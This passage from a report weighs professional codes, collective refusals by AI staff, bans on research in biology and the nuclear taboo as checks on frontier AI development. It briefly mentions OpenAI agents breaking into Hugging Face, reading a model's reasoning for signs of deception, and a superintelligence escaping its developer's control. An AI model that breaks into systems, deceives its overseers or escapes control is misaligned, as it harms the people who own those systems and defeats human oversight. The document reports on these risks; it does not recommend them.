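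Business customers and insurers would find it harder to detect a breach than the soy traders did. Satellites can show when someone clears a forest, but an evaluator sees a model only if the developer provides it, and may never learn about models the developer uses internally.

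## Professional codes and refusals by AI workers

Buyers and outside evaluators see only what a developer shows them, but the people who train a model know its test results and which tests the company skipped. They could follow a professional standard that forbids certain work, whoever asks for it, and because they are hard to replace, they can refuse that work together.

### What gives a professional standard force

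A professional standard is a rule about how members of an occupation must work. It has force when a member who breaks it can lose the licence needed to practise, when a body outside the employer hears complaints, and when the member's duty to patients, clients or the public comes before the employer's wishes. A surgeon told by a hospital to operate without the patient's consent has a strong reason to refuse, because obeying could end the surgeon's career.

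| | US doctors | US lawyers | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to work | State licence | Admission to a state bar | None needed |
| Who hears complaints | State medical board | State bar or court | The employer, or a professional society for its own members |
| Whose interests come first | The patient's | The client's, within duties to the court | The public's, under a voluntary code |
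| Heaviest professional penalty | Loss of the licence | Disbarment | Loss of membership |

The voluntary code in the last column belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society of computing professionals. It puts the public good first and calls for extraordinary care with machine learning systems. The ACM can expel members who break the code, but they can keep the same jobs. Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, identify this lack of legal accountability as a central difference from medicine. They also cite the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt's argument that doctors share the goal of their patients' health, while market demand sets the AI industry's goals. The lack of licensing in AI probably matters more, since civil engineers also work for commercial clients but in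 the United States can lose their licences over an unsafe bridge.

Licences rarely catch on unless the law requires them. The body that writes American engineering licence exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Most programmers did not legally need the licence. A compulsory licence for AI researchers would be a supply-side rule, although it would bind individuals as well as companies.

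### Does a code change decisions by itself?

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code on 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version and could open the full text. Everyone then read 11 vignettes about dilemmas at work and, for each, chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

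The code made no statistically significant difference on any vignette, for students or professionals. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software hid diesel cars' true emissions from inspectors. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code were willing to write software that evades a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not.

The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. By a rough calculation, a comparison of 49 people with 56 would fail to detect a difference of 20 percentage points almost half the time. The control group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured only what the code adds to a general reminder about ethics. Participants also faced no penalty for ignoring the code, whereas a doctor who ignores a medical board may lose their livelihood.

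Knowing about a real scandal may have more influence. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case afterwards would write the test-evading software, while 12 of the other 44 would. But students who follow such news may already have been more cautious.

McNamara and colleagues cite several studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code of ethics, and others that found no effect. Corrêa and colleagues describe later interviews at three Finnish health start-ups, where developers sometimes worried about ethics but had no clear way to act on their concerns. One developer thought the team's responsibility was to keep the project on schedule.

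### Doctors and executions

The American Medical Association has told doctors since 1980 not to take part in executions. Its rule covers monitoring the prisoner's vital signs, choosing injection sites and giving technical advice, as well as injecting the drugs. But in a survey that Neil Farber and colleagues published in 2001, 41% of the 413 doctors who replied were willing to do at least one of the forbidden tasks, and only 3% knew of any guidelines.

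The rule had the most effect when a court required medical skill. In February 2006 a federal judge told California that it could execute Michael Morales with its usual drugs only if an anaesthesia professional made sure he was unconscious. Two anaesthesiologists agreed, then withdrew hours before the scheduled execution when they learned that they might have to intervene if he woke. The state postponed the execution and has executed nobody since, although long litigation and a governor's moratorium in 2019 are also reasons for this.

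Missouri had a similar problem that year. A surgeon who had supervised dozens of its executions testified that he was dyslexic and had sometimes given less anaesthetic than planned. A judge ordered Missouri to use an anaesthesiologist. The state wrote to nearly 300 of them, and none agreed to take part.

Missouri got around the refusals. An appeals court accepted a procedure that did not need an anaesthesiologist, and a 2007 law hid the identities of execution staff and barred licensing boards from punishing them. North Carolina's medical board threatened the same year to discipline doctors who took part in executions, but the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the board had no power to do so, because state law required a doctor to be present. Other states rely on paramedics or trained prison staff to insert the needles. In 2024, Alabama began using nitrogen gas, which does not require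 anyone to find a vein.

The medical rule therefore delayed executions and changed who carried them out, but it did not end them. A profession's power to discipline its members usually comes from state law, and legislators can remove that power when the state wants the work done. Refusals are also much less effective once the state can replace the people who refuse, as the Pentagon could in February 2026 by turning from Anthropic to OpenAI.

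Doctors at least had a written rule before anyone asked them to help, but AI researchers had none when the Pentagon gave Anthropic its deadline. Two days before the deadline, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a nonprofit founded in 2024, was meeting in Paris. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind at the time of the meeting, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that people at the closing session voted almost unanimously, by a show of hands, for a statement defending Anthropic's right to do business freely. The organisers promised a poll of all members, but Turner says it never took place and no statement followed. The reasons he was given included the need for more time and uncertainty about which principle to cite.

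### Lawyers' duties when they use AI

A profession can also set standards for its members' use of AI. Lawyers, doctors and accountants could lose their existing licences for breaking these standards, so no new licence is needed.

Courts have applied lawyers' existing duties to their use of AI since 2023. That June, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented and then continuing to defend those citations. In June 2025, after a claim in which 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist, the High Court in London warned that lawyers who file false citations could face contempt proceedings as well as professional discipline. Governor Newsom has signed a law limiting the use of AI in legal practice, according to Law360's *Newsom Signs New AI Worker Protections, Atty Limits*.

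In a July 2024 ethics opinion, the American Bar Association explained how lawyers' existing duties apply to their use of AI. Lawyers must understand what an AI tool can and cannot do, protect clients' confidential information, and check the output. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may need to check less if experience with a specialised legal tool gives good reason to trust it.

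Lawyers' duty to check citations makes a reliable tool worth more. Suppose a brief has 30 citations, and checking each one takes ten minutes with one tool but three minutes with another that links every claim to the right passage of a real judgment (these numbers are invented). The second tool saves three and a half hours. At $300 an hour, the firm could pay up to $1,050 more for it on that brief alone. Without the duty to check, some lawyers would skip the work and buy the cheaper tool.

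Lawyers still need evidence of which tools are reliable. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested leading legal research products in 2024 and found that they gave false or misleading answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. One supplier had advertised its linked citations as free of hallucinations (invented material). Penalties have not made every lawyer careful. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed hundreds of court decisions about hallucinated material.

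False citations are unusually easy to catch, because the opposing lawyer can look up the case. But lawyers, like other business customers, have little reason to ask how a model's developer guards against catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

### Google from Project Maven to the Pentagon deal

Workers can refuse collectively without a professional code or licence. Employees can influence a company if losing them would harm it more than giving up the work they object to. In AI, very few people may be enough. Turner judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen to ten who were hard to replace, or even to one.

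In 2018, Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. After thousands of employees signed a petition against the project and several resigned, Google decided not to renew the contract (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Google then published AI principles that ruled out weapons designed mainly to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms. Turner credits the principles with leading Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract that year.

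The protest changed what Google would sell, but the military continued Maven with other suppliers, including Palantir. The new suppliers might not have done the work as well, but this was the same kind of leakage that limits consumer boycotts.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind and co-wrote the announcement, later said that the world had become more dangerous, that democratic values might not win out, and that AI companies therefore needed to work with governments. He thought the basic principle had not changed, because the benefits still had to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner objects that a principle should commit a company in advance, so that it can't talk itself out of it later.

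Turner is right that the change removed most of the pledge's value to outsiders. Anyone could tell whether a weapons contract broke a ban on weapons, but only Google can say how it weighed benefits against harms. Hassabis's argument supports doing some defence work, but not necessarily accepting every lawful use.

Google kept its internal review. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an ethics review, according to Bloomberg reporting that Turner quotes. Google's stated reason was a lack of resources.

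Two months later Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The contract says that the models are not intended, and should not be used, for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no veto over lawful operations and requires the company to help adjust safety filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, seemed to give some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance.

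### The letters of 2026

The largest joint protest began in the last days of February, as Anthropic's deadline approached, with an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided." It asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to keep refusing to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures. The total soon passed 450, almost 400 of them from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*, and eventually approached a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

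| Letter | Signatories | Request | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February | Nearly 1,000 at Google and OpenAI | Refuse mass surveillance and autonomous killing | Both companies signed deals for lawful uses, and OpenAI later tightened its surveillance terms |
| To Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, February | About 250, by Turner's count | Stop any deal that crosses the same lines | Dean backed Anthropic in court, and Google signed |
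| To Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, April | About 600, rising to around 1,000 | Refuse classified military work | Google signed |

More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed the April letter, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The signatories argued that Google could not monitor how anyone used its models on a classified network, so it would have to rely on what the Pentagon told it. Turner dates the first reports of the signed deal to 27 April, the day the press covered the letter.

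The protests may have delayed Google's deal. In March, employees of Google and OpenAI, including Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times then reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven and because its researchers had signed the brief. Google's staff had made it look like an unreliable supplier, which can discourage a buyer but also gives management a reason to prove that staff don't make the decisions.

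OpenAI's new limits on surveillance were the clearest concession, but at least one senior employee left anyway. Fortune (2026) reported the departure of Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led the company's hardware and robotics work.

Google's managers had advantages that they had lacked in 2018. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told the magazine that layoffs had weakened employees and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Most of Google's competitors had accepted similar terms, and Anthropic's treatment showed that refusing could harm a company.

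Resignations continued after the deal. A Google director left in June, according to *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026). Dean left in August to start a company with three other leading researchers, after Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep them. Pichai's efforts suggest a few star researchers do have the leverage Turner imagined, but there is no public evidence that Dean left over the Pentagon deal or had threatened to do so. Turner infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never made the threat, but Google might have heard such a threat and signed anyway.

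In October the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She also publicised a clause that barred DeepMind researchers for life from disparaging the company. Google said it would drop the restriction for new hires, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), and by December it was considering changing existing contracts too. Dropping the restriction could make it easier for former staff to warn the public about a model, though it wouldn't change the model itself.

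Organisers among DeepMind's London staff want union members to have the right to refuse projects they object to ethically, such as technology that automates killing (Steinhorn, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026). On 12 November, two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot on union recognition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google said it had acted in good faith. Management argues that a union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. British law partly supports this, because compulsory recognition normally covers only pay, hours and holidays. Even if staff win the ballot, they could still need Google's consent to negotiate over which projects they work on.

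Like QuitGPT's demands, these protests were almost all about how customers may use a model, not how developers test or release it. Turner does connect the Pentagon deal to loss of control. Developers can look for signs of deception by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and he expects a classified network would have no staff trained to do this. He accepts that the military could develop the expertise, and he is partly guessing about how it will run Gemini.

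### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the information was.

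*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) describes the account the researchers gave in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluation organisation OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that advanced models can still be monitored, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

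Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the three shared and what the rules allowed. OpenAI has a legitimate need for confidentiality, since leaked details of its security could help an attacker. But the company wrote the rules, investigated the breach and chose the penalty. A professional body like a medical board or bar association would at least have let someone outside the company judge whether the researchers had acted properly. California's SB 53 helps only partly, because it protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not those who report them to a private evaluator such as METR.

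The dismissals could also weaken outside testing. Evaluators learn a good deal from talking with a developer's staff, and researchers who think they might be fired for these conversations will probably say less.

### Staff leverage as AI does more of the research

AI researchers have influence because their skills are scarce, but the systems they are building could make those skills less scarce. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that automation was already reducing headcounts across the industry and making internal resistance harder. Steinhorn reported that some of the London organisers want a union now, before companies can claim that AI can replace researchers too.

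Suppose 1,000 people do all of a developer's research, and 200 of them stop work. The developer loses about a fifth of its output. If AI systems later do 80% of the research and the same 200 people stop, it loses only about 4%. These numbers are also invented.

That assumes the remaining human work is spread evenly and the company can do without any one part of it. If people still have to choose the experiments and approve each training run, the few who do this could halt development by refusing. Liguori makes a similar point about today's models. She says they need continuous maintenance, so developers could not withstand a strike. Automation might therefore concentrate workers' leverage in a small group before eliminating it. A small group can organise more easily than a thousand people, but the company can also pay its members more and choose them for their loyalty.

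Employees can also report unsafe practices. Liguori argues that AI regulation can't succeed unless workers are free to speak, because they see the technology develop before anyone else. A developer with fewer researchers has fewer people who might notice a skipped test and report it. Regulators who now rely partly on whistleblowers would then need another source of information, such as auditors with access to the company's internal records.

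## Norms against building a technology

A company can replace staff who refuse to build a technology, and a buyer can find another seller, unless everyone able to build it refuses. Biologists have sometimes agreed not to attempt certain experiments that no law yet forbade. Some campaigners hope AI developers will come to see superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work) as something they should likewise not attempt.

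### What makes people follow a norm

A social norm depends on two kinds of expectations, as the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains in *The Grammar of Society*. People believe that enough others follow the rule (empirical expectations), and that enough others expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't (normative expectations). Someone who would follow the rule regardless of what others did or expected has a moral conviction.

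Bicchieri thinks norms matter most where people's interests partly conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither cheated. A norm can make each player prefer to cooperate if the other does, but players go back to cheating if they stop expecting others to comply.

People's beliefs about what others do can conflict with their beliefs about what others think they should do, as when everyone condemns bribery but pays bribes anyway. *Do the Right Thing* (Bicchieri and Xiao, 2009) studied such conflicts using a game in which one player decides how to divide money with another, who has no say. When the two beliefs conflicted, only beliefs about what other players did predicted the choices. The stakes were small and the players were strangers, but the result suggests that a developer may be influenced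 more by what its rivals do than by what the public thinks it should do.

### Ten laboratories that would all prefer to stop

Suppose ten laboratories could each build a dangerous technology. A laboratory that holds back gets a payoff of 10 if the other nine also hold back, and 0 if any of them builds. A laboratory that builds gets 4 whatever the others do (these numbers are invented). Every laboratory therefore prefers that nobody builds.

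Let q be the probability that any one rival holds back, and assume that the rivals decide independently. Holding back is then the better choice when

10 × q^9 > 4

which requires q to be above about 90.3%. A laboratory that is 90% confident in each rival sees only a 39% chance that all nine will hold back, so it builds. The others reason the same way. All ten build and get 4 instead of 10, although none of them wanted this and each thought its rivals were fairly reliable.

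People can also badly underestimate how many others agree with them. Bicchieri cites interviews with landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. All of them said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but on average they guessed that only half of other landlords would. If each laboratory were that pessimistic and gave each of its nine rivals a 50% chance of holding back, it would put the chance that all nine would hold back at 0.2%.

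A public pledge could change these expectations if it were conditional. Each laboratory could promise to hold back once the other nine have signed and accepted inspections, so signing first would not put it at a disadvantage. If the signatures and inspections raised each laboratory's confidence in each rival from 90% to 95%, the chance that all nine would hold back would rise to 63%, and holding back would become the better choice. The pledges have to be public because each laboratory needs to know that the others have seen them too.

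This solution works because no laboratory in the example gains by building alone. If the only builder instead got 12, a laboratory that trusted its rivals completely would build. The pledge would then need a way to detect cheating and a penalty worth more than 2, such as the loss of funding or staff.

AI developers disagree about which of these situations they are in. A company has a strong reason to build superintelligence alone if it expects enormous profits, but no reason to if it expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Evidence of the danger could therefore make a norm against building it easier to keep, as well as giving people a reason to want one.

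### How a norm spreads

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes three stages in how norms spread among governments. A norm emerges when committed campaigners persuade some governments to adopt it. It then cascades as other governments join because they want to be respected or to belong. Finally, people internalise it, so hardly anyone thinks of breaking it.

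A norm can cascade much faster than it emerges. According to Finnemore and Sikkink, it took more than 80 years from the first American women's rights convention in 1848 for 20 countries to give women the vote, but another 48 did so in the next 20 years. Cascades rarely begin before about a third of countries have adopted the norm. In May 1997 about 60 countries supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines, and by December 124 backed the treaty.

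It also matters which countries join. Finnemore and Sikkink call a country critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain, which produced land mines, were more important to the ban than countries that had never made any. The United States refused to join, but the norm spread anyway. Petrova argues that the opposition of great powers can even help a norm start to spread, if campaigners and leading governments use it well.

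A ban on land mines is useful even without the United States, because every country that gives them up spares some civilians, but a norm against superintelligence could fail completely if one capable country or company ignored it. Whether the United States and China sign therefore matters much more than how many countries do.

Finnemore and Sikkink report an argument that norms spread best when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and the causal link between the act and the harm is short. Landmines meet both conditions, since a mine can blow off the leg of a child who steps on it. The link between training an AI model and a catastrophe is longer, and experts still dispute parts of it.

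### An experiment on committed minorities

A small group can sometimes change what everyone else does. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs within a group looked at a picture of a face, and each person typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always typed a different one.

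In five groups where confederates made up 21% or less of the members, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name by the last round. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25% and 31% of the members, and at least 72% of the other players switched. In one case, a single extra confederate changed the outcome.

Centola and colleagues explain the sudden change with a model in which players choose whichever name would have matched most often in the rounds they remember. If a player remembers 12 rounds and 15% of the group are confederates, the player will have met confederates in more than half of those rounds only about 0.07% of the time. If 25% are confederates, this happens about 1.4% of the time, or 20 times as often. Each player who switches makes the new name more common, so others become more likely to switch.

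The researchers warn that 25% is not a universal threshold. In their model, a group that is attached to its old convention needs a slightly larger minority to change it. More importantly, AI developers can gain by doing the opposite of their rivals, whereas the players didn't care which name won and earned money only by doing the same as their partners. If three of the nine companies in the Safety Index, a third of the group, stopped training more capable models, the other six would have fewer competitors and more reason to continue.

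The experiment also counted a change as successful once more than half of the other players had switched, but a majority wouldn't be enough to prevent a technology that one company can build. The result may apply better to researchers' norms about what work is respectable, because researchers care about their colleagues' approval and one who ignores it can't build a frontier model alone.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

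In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments, but to keep a few experiments off limits.

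The scientists therefore paused some kinds of research for about seven months, and they could expect to resume it. Most scientists who could do the experiments worked at universities and depended on public grants. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made precautions a condition of its funding, so breaking the rules could end a laboratory's research. The rules did not cover companies, though many promised to follow them. Congress considered several bills but passed none.

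Breaches of the NIH's rules weren't always visible. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material when they realised the carrier wasn't certified, and the public learned of the breach from the press months later. The NIH began to relax its rules in the late 1970s as evidence accumulated that the experiments were safer than Berg had feared.

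Berg wrote in 2008 that such an agreement would be harder to repeat, because the scientists of the 1970s mostly worked for public institutions and could speak freely. Most researchers who train frontier models work for companies, and their pay often includes shares.

### Heritable gene editing

Editing an embryo's genes changes the resulting child and any descendants. In October 2015 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a moratorium on such editing, NDTV reported. The committee warned that allowing it could "renew eugenics", according to UN News (2015). That December an international summit of scientists said it would be irresponsible to go ahead with such editing before researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed.

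In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Saez (2018) reported in *UN Biodiversity Convention Agrees On Precautionary Approach To Synthetic Biology* that the announcement surprised the world. A few American scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised against them, but none had warned the public. The norm against such editing had made his colleagues uncomfortable, but it had not established whom they should tell.

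He Jiankui edited human embryos with a small team and techniques that many fertility laboratories could learn, so a very large number of people could have broken the norm against it. Chinese guidelines already prohibited implanting edited embryos but set no criminal penalty. A Shenzhen court sentenced him in 2019 to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. A 2020 survey of national policies found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable genome editing, though a few of those allowed exceptions.

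The breach led scientists to condemn He Jiankui and governments to tighten their laws, so it seems to have strengthened the norm for a time. Most people also give up little by obeying the norm, because couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can usually have a healthy child by testing their embryos and choosing an unaffected one.

Private investors have since funded work that challenges the norm. In 2025 several American start-ups announced that they would work on editing embryos. One of them, Preventive, raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, and said it would not try to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until research showed that editing was safe. Federal law prevents the US Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start such a pregnancy, but the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had looked into working in other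 countries. In May 2025 three scientific and industry societies called for a ten-year international moratorium. The start-ups' research breaks the norm only if it leads to a pregnancy, but they are preparing to do what the norm forbids, and disapproval from academics has not kept investors away.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. It might spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal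 species, including humans.

The 38 scientists who signed the paper recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless compelling evidence shows that the organisms would be safe. Some of the signatories had wanted to build them. Kate Adamala had worked towards mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Because these signatories are giving up their own project, their warning is more credible than one from their competitors.

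Nobody can break the norm against creating mirror life yet, but RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) estimates that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years. Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) reports that no research group is known to be trying. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a project to build mirror cells (Ireland, *Danger in the mirror*, 2026), and Chinese and European funders backed related research. Scientists have since scaled back or abandoned these projects, and several American funders have said they won't pay for new ones.

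Scientists give up almost nothing by not building mirror bacteria. Mirror molecules could be used in long-lasting medicines, but chemists can produce them without a living cell. *Risks of mirror bacteria*, from the J. Craig Venter Institute, calls interest in the bacteria "currently academic". At a 2025 conference for Asilomar's 50th anniversary, "no one argued" that the benefits outweighed the risks, according to a report from the conference quoted in a presentation published by the National Academies.

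Even so, scientists have had trouble agreeing on rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, but by February 2026 no major scientific body had imposed one. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland that a ban on trying to create mirror life should be uncontroversial. Researchers disagree more about earlier steps, such as building a mirror version of the ribosome, the machinery cells use to make proteins. A mirror ribosome could make medicines cheaper to manufacture, but it would also be a step toward making a mirror cell.

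Many of the scientists want governments to act as well. Adamala and colleagues recommended monitoring purchases of some mirror molecules and considering new laws. In an article for Think Global Health, signatories of the warning wrote that "scientific self-restraint is not enough". Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe found that experts often thought self-regulation would be enough until she walked them through scenarios where it might fail. The Carnegie Endowment has convened a group to recommend policies. Starting early gives the scientists an advantage, but nobody knows whether the norm will hold once someone is able and willing to make a mirror cell.

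### The nuclear taboo

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that fear of retaliation can't fully explain this. For example, the United States did not use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, which had none. Tannenwald found that American officials increasingly regarded using nuclear weapons as illegitimate.

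Survey experiments suggest that the American public's aversion to using nuclear weapons is weaker than a taboo. In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory that was building a nuclear bomb. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both had a 90% chance of success, and about half did when the conventional strike's chance was lowered to 45%. In a 2017 study by Sagan and Valentino, almost 60% approved of a nuclear attack that would kill two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

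These respondents knew their answers wouldn't kill anyone, and the public doesn't decide whether to launch. Reid Pauly studied records of American war games and concluded in 2018 that officials and experts were more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the public seems to be. Even so, the surveys show that many people oppose using nuclear weapons mainly when another weapon would work as well. A norm that rests on such opinions could weaken when breaking it becomes useful.

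Nine countries have nuclear weapons and could break the norm against using them. If one did, everyone would know at once, and other nuclear powers might retaliate. The norm does not cover building the weapons, and countries had built about 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. This makes it a poor precedent for a norm against developing superintelligence, because if such a system could escape its developer's control, building it could be enough to cause a disaster.

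### How AI compares with these cases

| Restraint | Who could break it | Would others notice? | What people gave up | What stood behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Mostly university laboratories | Not always | Seven months of some experiments | NIH funding rules from 1976 |
| Heritable gene editing | Many skilled laboratories | Perhaps only after a birth | Little, because embryo testing usually works | Laws in many countries |
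| Mirror life | Nobody yet | Perhaps, from purchases of materials | Almost nothing | Refusals by some funders |
| Nuclear weapons in war | Nine countries | Immediately | Using the weapons, but not having them | The threat of retaliation |

The biologists gave up little in all three cases. AI developers would give up far more by stopping work on frontier AI, since Anthropic and OpenAI together were bringing in more than $100 billion a year by the autumn of 2026. Funders also supported the biologists' restraint in two of the cases, while AI's investors are paying developers to continue.

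AI does have the advantage that few companies can train a frontier model, and training one takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide completely. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that governments use these constraints to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to monitor and halt dangerous development. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers human extinction the likely result of the present course. They want the off switch ready before there is political will to use it, and warn that AI projects may become harder to observe. In the ten-laboratory example, the off switch would provide both the inspections and the penalty.

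Biologists could also draw a clearer line than AI developers, since they can ban a mirror bacterium while continuing to make mirror molecules for medicine. A developer that trains a more capable model to write software may not know in advance what else the model will be able to do.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in modern AI, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who had advised President Obama, also signed. Within weeks, more than 100,000 people had signed.

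None of the chief executives of the leading American developers signed. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had all signed a statement in May 2023 that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but it didn't ask them to stop anything. A letter in March 2023 had asked developers to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months, but no leading developer did. Elon Musk signed that letter and announced xAI in July.

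The 2025 statement could therefore change what developers think others expect of them, but it gave them no reason to expect their rivals to stop. Its wording also lets developers keep training more capable models and say that these aren't superintelligent. But a short statement without technical details probably attracted a wider range of people than a precise one would have. Legislators can define superintelligence later, as the sponsors of a bill in Congress have tried to do.

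Some developers seem to have the conditional preferences that Bicchieri describes. Anthropic cited its competitors as the reason for dropping its promise to pause. When asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one, Hassabis said he thought so. Campaigners had gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office the previous September to get a similar commitment.

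An answer in an interview is much weaker than the conditional pledge in the ten-laboratory example because it doesn't specify what work would stop, who would have to join, or how anyone would check compliance. Campaigners could ask each developer to publish those terms. A company that wants to stop if others do would lose little by publishing them, so a refusal would suggest that a company has reasons besides competition for continuing.

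### What the public thinks

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% said so, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026). Frazier warns that developers risk a mass movement against AI if a few people who seem out of touch keep making the decisions.

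Polls like these measure private opinions. A norm also requires people to know that others share their opinion and to treat people differently if they ignore it. Pollsters could ask whether people think their neighbours want AI to slow down, and whether they would think less of a friend who took a job at a frontier developer. If most people underestimate how many others are worried, as the Oregon landlords underestimated one another, publishing the results could strengthen a norm.

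Concern also doesn't always lead to action. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab reported a trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of how willing people were to act, environmental harm scored 100 and human extinction scored 14, the lowest score. The public may therefore put more pressure on developers over electricity and water than over loss of control.

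### Should campaigners stigmatise frontier work?

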